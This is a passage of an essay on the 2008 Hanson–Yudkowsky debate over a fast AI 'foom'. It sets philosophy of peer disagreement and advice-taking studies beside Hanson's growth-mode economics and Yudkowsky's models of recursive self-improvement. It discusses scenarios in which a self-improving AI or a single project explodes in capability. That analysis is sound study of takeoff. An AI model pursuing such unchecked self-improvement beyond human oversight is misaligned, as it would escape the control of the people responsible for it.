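Elga supported the third step by supposing the opposite. Suppose Alice can reasonably be 70% confident that she is right whenever she and Bob disagree. They judge a long series of horse races and compare their verdicts without ever learning who won. Alice would conclude that she was right in about 70% of the disputed races, and so become extremely confident that she is the better judge. This would be absurd, even if she had in fact judged the races better, because she has checked her verdicts only against Bob's.

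Christensen reached a similar result from a medical case. If Alice disagrees with a colleague whose diagnoses are slightly more reliable than hers, she should treat the patient according to the colleague's diagnosis, even though she finds only her own reasoning convincing. The patient would certainly want her to. If a slight advantage should move her more than halfway to the colleague's opinion, equal reliability should presumably move her about halfway.

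His argument requires Alice's grounds for blaming Bob to be independent of the calculation Bob disputes. She can't reason that Bob made the mistake because the answer is $43 and he said $45. She may discount his opinion if he is drunk, or if the question is whether his own child is the best violinist in the school, since parents are known to be unreliable about that.

Suppose Bob had said each share was $450, which is more than the whole bill. Alice can surely ignore him, apparently just because she is certain he is wrong. Christensen answered that checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that Alice has no reason to think Bob made that check. Elga answered that even before the calculation, Alice would have expected to be right in any case where Bob's figure struck her as insane. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, accepts the view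 but finds both explanations inadequate.

Great confidence is not enough by itself to justify dismissing an equally informed opponent. In another of Christensen's examples, Alice is sure that Bob's ticket has lost a lottery with a million tickets. Checking a ticket requires adding up three long numbers. Alice adds them and finds no match, but Bob adds them and says he has won. If he isn't joking, her confidence should fall a long way, because he is no more likely than she is to have added wrongly. In the same way, Hanson could not dismiss Yudkowsky merely by pointing out that he himself was 99% sure there would be no foom.

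If the two had been peers, they would have had to agree on a probability between 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%. Adopting either figure would have left them less to argue about, but it would not have shown which of them had misread the evidence.

### What the original evidence is worth

Kelly (2011) objected in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose Alice gives a claim a 20% probability, Bob gives it 80%, and their shared evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly accepted that Alice should move somewhat, but found it implausible that she should move as far as Bob, since only Bob misjudged the evidence.

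Kelly started from the premise that a reasonable belief depends on all the evidence a person has. After Alice and Bob compare notes, they have their original evidence plus the facts that she said 20% and he said 80%. An opinion, like the colour of litmus paper, is evidence to the extent that it reliably indicates how things are. Kelly therefore saw no reason to go by the opinions alone and ignore the original evidence. On his alternative, which he called the total evidence view, Alice should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%.

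He also described two people who badly misjudge their evidence. The evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, but one person is 70% confident and the other 90%. If they split the difference at 80%, the equal weight view seems to make that the reasonable opinion, even though both original estimates were mistaken.

Kelly still gave weight to peers' opinions. He imagined a mathematician who has found a correct proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one by one. Each independently calls it unsound. She would be unreasonable to remain practically certain that it is correct. If the whole profession's rejection should reduce her confidence, the first colleague's should reduce it a little. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions matter more relative to the original evidence, and in extreme cases they outweigh it almost completely.

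Kelly was probably right that whoever read the evidence correctly in 2008 was entitled to move less. But this could not have helped Hanson or Yudkowsky decide how far to move, since each believed he had read it correctly. Christensen made a related point with the example of a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that causes errors in such calculations in 99% of the people who take it. She may be among the unaffected 1%, and her dose may be right, but she still has to get someone to check it. A peer's disagreement is weaker evidence of error than the drug is, but Christensen thinks it calls for the same kind of caution.

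### Whether the evidence allows only one answer

Perhaps neither person has made a mistake. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence in a claim rational. Permissivists such as Kelly deny this. Kelly described two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident in a claim and the other slightly less, who both recognise that either figure is reasonable. It isn't obvious why they should change their minds when they learn of each other's view. He concluded that anyone who holds the equal weight view has to accept uniqueness, which in Bayesian terms means that there is a single rational prior. Uniqueness is a stronger claim than the one Hanson defended in his work on the origins of priors, since two people could share a prior even if other priors were also rational.

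Christensen had defended uniqueness in 2007. In his example, two doctors know the same facts about a gravely ill patient. One gives more weight to an explanation's simplicity and is 65% confident of diagnosis A. The other gives more weight to its fit with the data and is 65% confident of diagnosis B. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thought the first doctor could not order it while admitting that the evidence supported her colleague's opinion just as well as her own.

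He later changed his mind about the connection. He explained to Marshall, in *Disagreement*, that the doubt a peer's dissent raises is about one's reliability. He imagined two weather forecasters who disagree about tomorrow, and an oracle who tells them that both forecasts are perfectly rational. A forecaster whose opponent has been right at least as often in past disagreements still has reason to be less sure of the weather. This seems the better way to put the conciliatory case, and it makes permissivism much less useful as a defence. Even if 1% and 10% were both rational responses to the evidence in 2008, the two men were trying to find out what would happen, and a rational estimate can still be inaccurate.

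Christensen told Marshall that, by the standard of his own conciliatory view, he should not be highly confident in it, because many excellent philosophers reject such views. He suspected that he was a bit more confident than he should be by that standard.

### How people weigh advice in practice

Psychologists have measured how much people change their views when they learn someone else's opinion. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies in which people gave advice less weight than their own estimates, and a fourth that measured how much people would pay for it. Participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. They formed opinions of advisers quickly, and advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

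Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 events from the past 300 years. The students then saw each question again, together with their first answer and an estimate that the computer had drawn at random from 50 made by other students, and gave a final answer. They earned a bonus of one shekel, about 30 cents, for every final answer that was more accurate than average. Yaniv measured the weight they gave the advice as

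weight of advice = distance moved ÷ distance between first answer and advice

so that 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means splitting the difference and 1 means adopting it. The mean was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Yaniv also reports that people in an experiment by Harvey and Fischer in 1997 had moved 20–30% of the way to an adviser's estimate.

One of Yaniv's sample questions asks when the Suez Canal opened. The first answer is 1905 and the advice is 1830. A student who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would have settled on 1885. Averaging the two dates would have given 1867 or 1868, and the canal opened in 1869. Averaging rarely comes this close, but *Seeking advice* summarises research finding that it is usually the most successful strategy and that people combine their estimates with the advice only some of the time.

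In his studies, Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. He suggested that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Christensen would not accept that as a justification, because when Alice judged in advance that she and Bob were equally likely to be wrong, she already knew that she would have convincing reasons in mind for whatever answer she reached.

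People benefit less from additional advisers than they should. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) cite earlier work in which people gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight. In their own study, *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, participants used other people's estimates to estimate the calories in various foods. Participants who could not form their own opinion beforehand were more accurate than those who could.

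These experiments probably exaggerate how unreasonable people are. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants bring habits from a world in which trusting others too much can be very harmful. The students also saw only numbers from strangers, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky could read each other's reasons for a month. Still, both men knew a great deal about the subject and their figures were far apart, the conditions in which Yaniv's participants revised their estimates least.

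### Whether Hanson and Yudkowsky were peers

Even on the equal weight view, Hanson and Yudkowsky had to give each other's conclusions as much weight as their own only if they regarded each other as peers on AI takeoff in particular. In *Disagreement*, also titled "A Good Peer is Hard to Find", King asked how often people who disagree really are peers. Elga thought they rarely are in disputes about large and messy subjects. He described two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth intelligent and well informed, but they have also discussed souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. Even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it, so she does not count her as a peer.

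Hanson and Yudkowsky were in much the same position. Unlike the diners, who could compare their records on past bills, they had no record of past disputes about takeoff. They also disagreed about many related questions. Yudkowsky thought, for example, that the visible flaws in human thinking left a lot of room for easy improvement beyond the human level. Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. By Elga's standard, each could reasonably have declined to treat the other as a peer.

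This is too easy a way out of the problem, because it lets people who disagree about ten related questions listen to each other less than people who disagree about one. Elga even held that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related issues, her disagreement should make you more confident. The result depends on how much of one's reasoning one sets aside. If Hanson had set aside only his reasoning about foom, he could still have counted Yudkowsky's other opinions against him. If he had set aside his reasoning about the whole cluster of issues, he would have had only Yudkowsky's general ability and honesty to judge by, and would have had to take him much more seriously. Christensen's independence requirement should determine how much to set aside, but he told Marshall that he had not yet found a precise version he was happy with.

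One can try to judge a disputant by his record instead. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would have been unreasonable to be very confident in a fast takeoff in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments for it had significant gaps. But someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of those arguments will not see the same gaps, so judging his record this way is hardly independent of the original dispute.

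In 2008 Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky's growth rate was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers, growth economists and other specialists would estimate. On both Elga's view and Kelly's, the size of that majority matters if the specialists have judged the question independently. But Hanson did not show that they had considered this scenario.

Hanson has since taken a position between the two camps. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he holds that among people of similar expertise, one may reject an apparent consensus only with specific evidence that the topic strongly impairs most people's thinking. For example, when his wife wakes him to say he is snoring, he often denies it, and she can safely disagree because he is half asleep. It isn't enough to presume that one's opponents must be biased in some unseen way. He would also give more freedom to disagree to someone who lacks credentials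 but knows a subject nearly as well as anyone alive, as long as earlier discoverers would not quickly have gained money or status by being right about it. Yudkowsky could have claimed that exception in 2008, but Hanson would first have wanted to know why anyone should accept the origins of life and of human minds as the right comparisons for AI.

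## Two models fitted to the same history

Hanson drew his comparison from economic history. In his model, the economy grows in modes, long eras in which it doubles at a roughly steady rate, and occasionally jumps to a much faster mode. Yudkowsky's model describes whatever produces improvements, such as natural selection or the human brain, and what happens once it can improve itself. Both men could fit their models to the known past, but the models predict very different futures.

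### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's list of jumps, which Yudkowsky (2008) quoted in *The Weak Inside View*, has perhaps four entries: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The growth rates come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces, going back two million years. Direct estimates cover only the last century or two. For most earlier dates, Hanson used figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred from population.

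Hanson assumed that each mode grows exponentially. He combined the output of an old mode, x, with that of a new one, y:

total output = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

The number a sets how sharply the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the two outputs add up, but if it is large, the total follows the larger output and the changeover is sudden. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, which makes the industrial revolution much more gradual than the farming one. Hanson's explanation was that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

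| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | About 145 times |

The figure for animal brains refers to the size of the largest brains, since there was no economy to measure. The date for industry follows from the gradual changeover, though it looks wrong. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and the model treats that as a stage in the shift from a doubling time of 909 years to one of 6.3 years.

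Hanson's preferred model misses the data by 1.7% on average. A single hyperbola, which accelerates smoothly, misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. A plain sum of four exponentials does almost as well as Hanson's model, with an average error of 1.8%, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry that is hard to match to anything in history.

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble an earlier one. With a current doubling time of 6.3 years, the next would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The sum of four exponentials ends in a mode with a 15-year doubling time and includes some smaller speed-ups, so the same method gives anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. The two curves fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts of the next doubling time differ by a factor of up to 160.

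In the debate, Hanson forecast an economic doubling time of a week to a month. He explained it in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) with rounder numbers. The doubling time fell from about 250,000 years to 900 and then to 15, speed-ups of about 250 and 60 times, and another such jump would bring it to that range. The arithmetic is slightly off, because dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. Starting from the older paper's 6.3 years gives roughly the range he stated.

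Hanson's estimates of the date were even less precise. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so a jump might already be overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans, the jump would come around 2075. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cited an early version of the forecast in which the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without this change, though he had warned that the uncertainty was large.

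According to an article in IEEE Spectrum, if the jump in growth were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

Hanson also tried his method on data that stopped at 1900. The sum of four exponentials would have forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model would have forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of the industrial mode around 2060. But it got the new doubling time almost right, at 6.4 years, and he concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates. These results are some evidence for the curves, but industrial growth was already under way by 1900, so they don't show that anyone could have used the method to predict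 the industrial revolution from farming data.

Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of exponentials stopped. Hanson gave a 1/4 to 1/2 probability that it would not continue roughly as it had, which he called "one or two bits of surprise". So he was far less sure that the series would continue than that there would be no foom.

Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson forecast a doubling time of a month whatever caused the next jump. That seemed to him much too fast if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, and much too slow if it were a self-improving AI. For the drugs, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He agreed that different inventions might bring different growth rates, but he was unsure which would bring which rate.

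### What machine labour does to growth

The series of modes gives no reason why growth should speed up again. Hanson's best candidate was machine labour, and he worked out its effect with a standard equation for how much an economy produces:

Y = A × L<sup>α</sup> × K<sup>β</sup> × M<sup>γ</sup>

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson used 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, so 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input without improving the technology less than doubles output, which is one form of diminishing returns.

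He then split labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. The human population grows at its own pace. Machine workers are different, because investors can build as many as will pay for themselves, and they get cheaper as computers do. While machines are too expensive to replace people, the economy's steady growth rate is

growth = (technology growth + α × population growth + γ × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

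Once machines do the work, labour's exponent of 0.25 moves from the population term to the computer term. Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, that population grows by 1.5% and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. The results are:

- Before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3%
- After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 = 45%

The doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. The numerator becomes five times as large because falling computer prices now affect a 27 percent share instead of 2 percent. The denominator halves because the economy can now use its output to build workers.

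The speed-up comes from the growing number of machines and their falling cost. The calculation doesn't require machines to be smarter than people or to become smarter over time. Human wages rise with the economy at first and later fall as fast as computer prices, although people who own capital could still grow rich. If there are still a few jobs that only humans can do, with an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18.

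In this version, technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. Hanson also tried "learning by doing", in which technology improves with the economy's total past output and computers get cheaper as the world gains experience with them. He chose the strength of these effects so that the economy still doubled every 16 years before machine labour. Then he moved a tiny part of labour's exponent from people to machines. Lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, growth no longer had a steady rate and kept accelerating.

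Hanson's own framework can therefore produce an explosion. He used the fixed-rate version for his main results because he wanted conservative estimates. But the explosion in his equations happens across the whole economy, where everybody's experience improves everybody's technology and no single project pulls ahead.

### Optimisation power and recursion

In June 2008, Yudkowsky wrote, "You are drawing the wrong graph". He wanted to plot the output of an improvement process against the optimisation power that goes in, rather than against time.

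He used "optimisation power" to mean the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Shaking car parts together at random will almost never produce a car, so a process that reliably produces cars must have a lot of this power. It can be measured in bits. A result that a random search would need about a trillion tries to match represents 40 bits, since 2<sup>40</sup> is about a trillion. Natural selection and human intelligence are both optimisation processes, though natural selection has no mind and works very slowly.

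Yudkowsky distinguished the object level, the things a process improves, from the meta level, the process itself. In biology, cats and butterflies are at the object level, and natural selection is at the meta level. Better cats do not make natural selection work better. A few biological changes did, such as the evolution of sex, which let selection recombine genes from two parents. He saw the same pattern in human technology. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have the same basic design as those of the first farmers.

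He thought that, historically, roughly constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and that roughly constant brains had then produced technology that grew exponentially or a little faster. He saw no sign that better brains had become much harder to find. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times.

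An AI that understands its own design could join the two levels. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. That is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm. It can install the new one and be better at the next task, which may be another part of itself. Yudkowsky called this recursion, and wrote it as a change of equation:

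y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y)

In the equation on the left, progress y depends on how much time has passed, because something in the background drives it at a constant rate. In the equation on the right, the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already been made.

His example was a man who buys bonds. With $100,000 in bonds at 5%, he gets $5,000 a year. If he spends it all, he gets $5,000 the next year too, and his total receipts rise in a straight line. If he puts 80% of each payment into more bonds, his holdings grow by 4% a year:

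y = $100,000 × 1.04<sup>t</sup>

After 20 years he has about $219,000 in bonds, and after 40 years about $480,000, which pay him $24,000 a year.

Yudkowsky insisted that the feedback had to be both strong and repeated. A man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one $10,000 bond with a $500 coupon has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, to $100,500. If he instead buys a $100 bond every year, the feedback is repeated but weak. The test of strong feedback is whether increasing the output raises the rate of production. Suppose the man receives an unexpected $10,000. His future earnings hardly change if he buys his usual $100 bond and spends the rest, but they rise permanently if he habitually invests half of any windfall.

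He did not think anyone could solve such an equation to describe a real AI, whose improvement would involve a chain of processes with jumps and bottlenecks, with recursion exaggerating every irregularity. He drew only the qualitative conclusion that an AI that feeds its improvements back into itself should either stall quickly or take off. It would keep improving at a pace comfortable for humans only if the returns diminished at just the right rate.

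### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky used a simplified form of Moore's law, in which computer speeds double every 18 months. Some readers of the blog thought this was already recursive, because chip designers use computers. Yudkowsky applied his test by guessing that the next doubling might take 19 months if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, and 17 months if they had computers from ten years in the future. By that estimate, the feedback from faster computers to chip design is weak.

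He then supposed that the engineers are emulations running on the newest chips, and that the rest of the economy runs on them too, with robots that speed up at the same rate. A doubling still takes 18 months of the engineers' thinking time. But after the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes nine calendar months.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed during it | Calendar time needed | Total calendar time |
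|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 2× | 9 months | 27 months |
| 3rd | 4× | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 4th | 8× | 2.25 months | 33.75 months |
| 10th | 512× | About a day | 35.96 months |

The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36, so a naive extrapolation has computing speed reaching infinity after 36 months, as Yudkowsky (2013) put it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He also gave a continuous version, in which the elapsed thinking time y satisfies dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite when the date t reaches C. For an 18-month doubling time, C is about 26 months instead of 36, because the researchers move to slightly faster chips continuously instead of waiting for a full doubling.

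Physical limits would stop the process long before it reached infinity. Ordinary setbacks would still happen but would pass quickly. If the engineers got stuck for ten years of thinking time while running at 64 times human speed, about eight weeks would pass in the outside world. The loop also passes the test that Intel failed, because giving these researchers chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster by the calendar.

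Yudkowsky acknowledged that the scenario was unrealistic. It was also not the part of the problem he cared about most, because it dealt only with faster minds and he expected far more from better-designed ones.

### One law, two clocks

People usually state Moore's law in calendar time, but the same data fit a law stated in thinking time, where chip speeds double with every 18 months researchers spend working on the problem. Human brains have run at the same speed for as long as chips have existed, so a calendar year has always been a year of thinking. No statistical test on the past data can therefore tell the two laws apart.

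The two models make different predictions as soon as the researchers speed up. If the engineers start running on their own chips today, the calendar law predicts that computers will be four times as fast in 36 months, while the thinking-time law predicts that they will have reached the limits of physics by then.

Yudkowsky preferred the thinking-time law because of what he knew about causes. Engineers improve chips by thinking and experimenting, and the passing of calendar time does not itself improve them. In 2013 he imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would experience the span from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in 20.9 hours of our time. He asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to design the next chip.

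The calendar law surely fails in a case like that, but this doesn't establish the exact form of the thinking-time law that gives 36 months. Yudkowsky noted that Intel had invested exponentially more money and researcher-hours in each generation of chips. Past doublings took 18 months with a growing workforce, and a fixed team might have found each one harder than the last. His scenario avoids this difficulty because the entire economy runs on the chips, so investment and the workforce speed up along with the thinking. For the same reason, it gives little support to the idea that one project could speed up this way while the rest of the world stayed at its old speed.

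### Hockey sticks, loops and stalls

On 4 December 2008, the day before Yudkowsky posted the chip calculation, Hanson published "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". The title refers to dot-com companies' forecasts, which showed sales staying flat for a while and then shooting up. Hanson imagined a company that has studied many models of demand for its product, almost all of which fall into two classes. In the slow class, investors lose most of their million dollars, and in the fast class, they soon make billions. The company argues that the investment is a bargain even if the fast class has only a 0.1% chance of being right.

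Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Even if half of all possible models produce explosive growth, he argued, that has no bearing on how often it happens. Species and nations also have complicated dynamics, and few ever grow a thousand-fold. His best evidence for lasting acceleration was human history, where growth sped up in three sudden jumps, so he expected another jump rather than a smooth upward curve.

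Yudkowsky answered that most AIs would not take off either, and that a good AI design was harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But he argued that Microsoft and Google do exist, so no universal law forbids such growth, however many other companies made silly forecasts. This is fair, but Hanson had not called explosions impossible, and his point about how rare they are still stands.

Hanson also thought recursion was nothing new. Growth theory has many loops in which one kind of growth makes another easier. A larger population contains more inventors. Cheaper transport lets firms serve larger regions and specialise more, and some of them specialise in transport, which makes it cheaper again. Loops like these had been running for centuries, and Hanson pointed out that they need not make growth accelerate.

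Yudkowsky replied that recursion is the difference between a system whose final output feeds back into the process that started the chain and one whose output does not. For Intel, he said, the question was whether much better computers would speed up its research tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked how large a speedup counted as "tremendous". He thought Yudkowsky could perhaps define it in a very simple model, but did not see how to apply that definition to a realistic one.

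Hanson also objected that the chip model was "extremely stark". In economic models, a single quantity of labour stands for the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. The chip model varies only the speed of thought and holds everything else constant. Yudkowsky had a good answer as far as labour goes. Someone with a hundred times the computing power can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many researchers, or choose any mixture of the two, and will do whatever works best. The gain must therefore be at least as large as the gain from speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers separately.

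The rest of the economy is harder to account for. In Hanson's equation, making all labour a hundred times as productive while leaving capital and technology unchanged raises output by a factor of 100<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 3.2. In Yudkowsky's chip scenario, everything runs a hundred times as fast because he assumed sensors, robots and factories would keep up. He acknowledged that if they did not, one would have to use their rate of improvement instead of the chips'.

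Yudkowsky also argued that many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from bad incentives, regulation, taxes and the difficulty of running large organisations, which he did not expect to affect a single mind. He asked why anyone should think diminishing returns were fundamental. Hanson answered that people pick the low-hanging fruit first. Yudkowsky's next comment dealt only with the definition of recursion. Hanson's point does seem to apply to a single mind, since the easiest improvements to a program come first however well its author is organised. Yudkowsky also cited the smooth evolution of the human brain as evidence against diminishing returns. Hanson thought the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to rule them out, and Yudkowsky had himself mentioned that intelligent design might run into them where blind evolution did not.

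Yudkowsky accepted that recursive self-improvement can stall instead of leading to an explosion. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, can optimise its own code and become perhaps 50% faster, but running it on itself again gains nothing more. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, improved some of them and then stopped making progress. In 2013 Yudkowsky described an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI gets only logarithmic returns on its work. Investing 1,000 units of effort returns about 6.908. Reinvesting that return raises the figure to 6.915, and after that it barely moves.

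A loop that keeps going can still be fast or slow. In the first nuclear reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average of 1.0006. Yudkowsky thought an AI that rewrites its own software or gets more computers would similarly go round the loop much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

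His equation also allows outcomes between a stall and an explosion. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to y<sup>p</sup>. If p is greater than 1, y reaches infinity in a finite time. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like the reinvested bonds. If p is between 0 and 1, y keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. With p = 1/2, it grows roughly as the square of time. Yudkowsky told Hanson that with "sublinear returns" the recursive version would be slower than the original, but his own formula contradicts this, since it turns y = √t into growth of about t²/4. He was right that steady exponential growth needs an exact value of p. But values between 0 and 1 cover a wide range of futures in which an AI keeps improving itself for decades without exploding, and in 2008 neither man had a measurement of p for AI research.

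## Why history could not choose between the models

Neither man could measure how strongly AI research would feed back on itself, so they argued from history. They agreed about what had happened but described it differently, and much of each man's forecast followed from his description.

### Hammers and hemlock

An abstraction is a description that leaves out some details of a thing so that one can compare it with others. On 19 November 2008, Hanson gave the example of a hammer. One needs its weight and volume to estimate how hard it would be to carry in a tool kit, but its texture and colours to judge whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing it with a mask of similar colours helps only in judging how it would look.

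Yudkowsky had worried that forecasts from trends rely on "surface" features. Hanson answered that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that the only issue is whether an abstraction suits the question. He reserved the word "analogy" for what people do when they can't identify the relevant features. They notice that two things are alike in some commonly interesting way, and guess that they are alike in others.

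Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, that somebody still has to choose the features. Weight and volume are not quite enough for the tool kit, since a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would be awkward to carry. People see this at once because they imagine trying to pack the pin. Their understanding of causes therefore guides their choice of abstraction, and Yudkowsky thought the same was true of Hanson's history. To use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

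He then gave two ways to predict what hemlock will do to Socrates. The outside view starts from a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar to the new one. Other people who drank hemlock died, so Socrates can be expected to die too. The inside view starts from the causes at work in the case itself. Coniine, a poison in hemlock, stops nerves from controlling muscles, and Socrates has the kind of body chemistry it works on. This reasoning could give the right answer even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

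One reader complained that the comparison was unfair because it set what a five-year-old might say against what a graduate might say. The comments also raised a better question: how much does one know about the underlying mechanism? The chemist relies on past cases too, but of molecules rather than people. Both kinds of evidence are excellent for Socrates, but for AI, Hanson had three or four past jumps in growth, and Yudkowsky had a theory of minds that nobody had yet used to build one.

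### When the outside view works

People who know a project from the inside often forecast it badly. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this all along but had not applied it to his own project, which took eight years.

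Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for projects like that one, where many similar cases exist and people tend to be too optimistic. For a moon rocket, whose parts behave in well-known ways, he would calculate the result directly. He thought self-improving AI was too new for either method. For such cases he recommended the "weak inside view", which means drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions from a picture of the causes. It would let him say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that the doubling time should halve. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* gives him some support, since it concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent and that a reference class is harder to choose when precedents are scarce.

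But the weak inside view had no track record. Yudkowsky could not think of a past case in which it had clashed with an extrapolated trend. His favourite example was the first self-copying molecule. No one could have predicted what followed from earlier trends, and he argued that only someone who modelled the causes in detail had any chance of predicting it. Yet he admitted that, as a spectator, he might have expected the molecules to fill their tidal pool and stop there.

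### Engelbart's tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the same real attempt at self-improvement. Hanson's opening post imagined a toolmaking company called UberTool. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing.

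Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for their users, and he led a skilled team for years, though he never suggested that it might take over the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anybody who doubted the UberTool plan should believe that a small AI project could succeed.

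Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a *mouse?*" After reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper, he took the comparison more seriously and answered that Engelbart had been "insufficiently recursive". A word processor saves a writer from retyping pages, but the hard part of writing happens in the brain, where the software can't help. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of the work spent struggling with the typewriter, the 20% gain he expected would be 2%. His team also got nearly all its technology from other people. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up overall progress by 0.5%.

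Kaj Sotala's summary, in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, gives another version of the calculation. A 50% gain in something that supplies 5% of a system's performance adds 2.5%, while the same gain in something that supplies half of it adds 25%. If every 1% the system gains then lets it improve that part by another 1%, the first system gains 2.5%, then 0.125%, and ends up about 2.6% better. The second gains 25%, then 12.5%, then 6.25%, and ends up 50% better. Neither comes close to a foom, because on this assumption the gains shrink toward zero unless the part that improves supplies all of the system's performance.

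Yudkowsky's explanation fits the facts, but he produced it decades after the project failed, and his percentages were guesses. Hanson asked whether he thought modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than 1950 tools did. Yudkowsky replied that only gains people could reinvest in better tools mattered, and neither man had a measurement of those. If Yudkowsky's account is right, we should expect Engelbart to fail under both models, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the case should hardly have changed either man's view.

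### Farming and wolves

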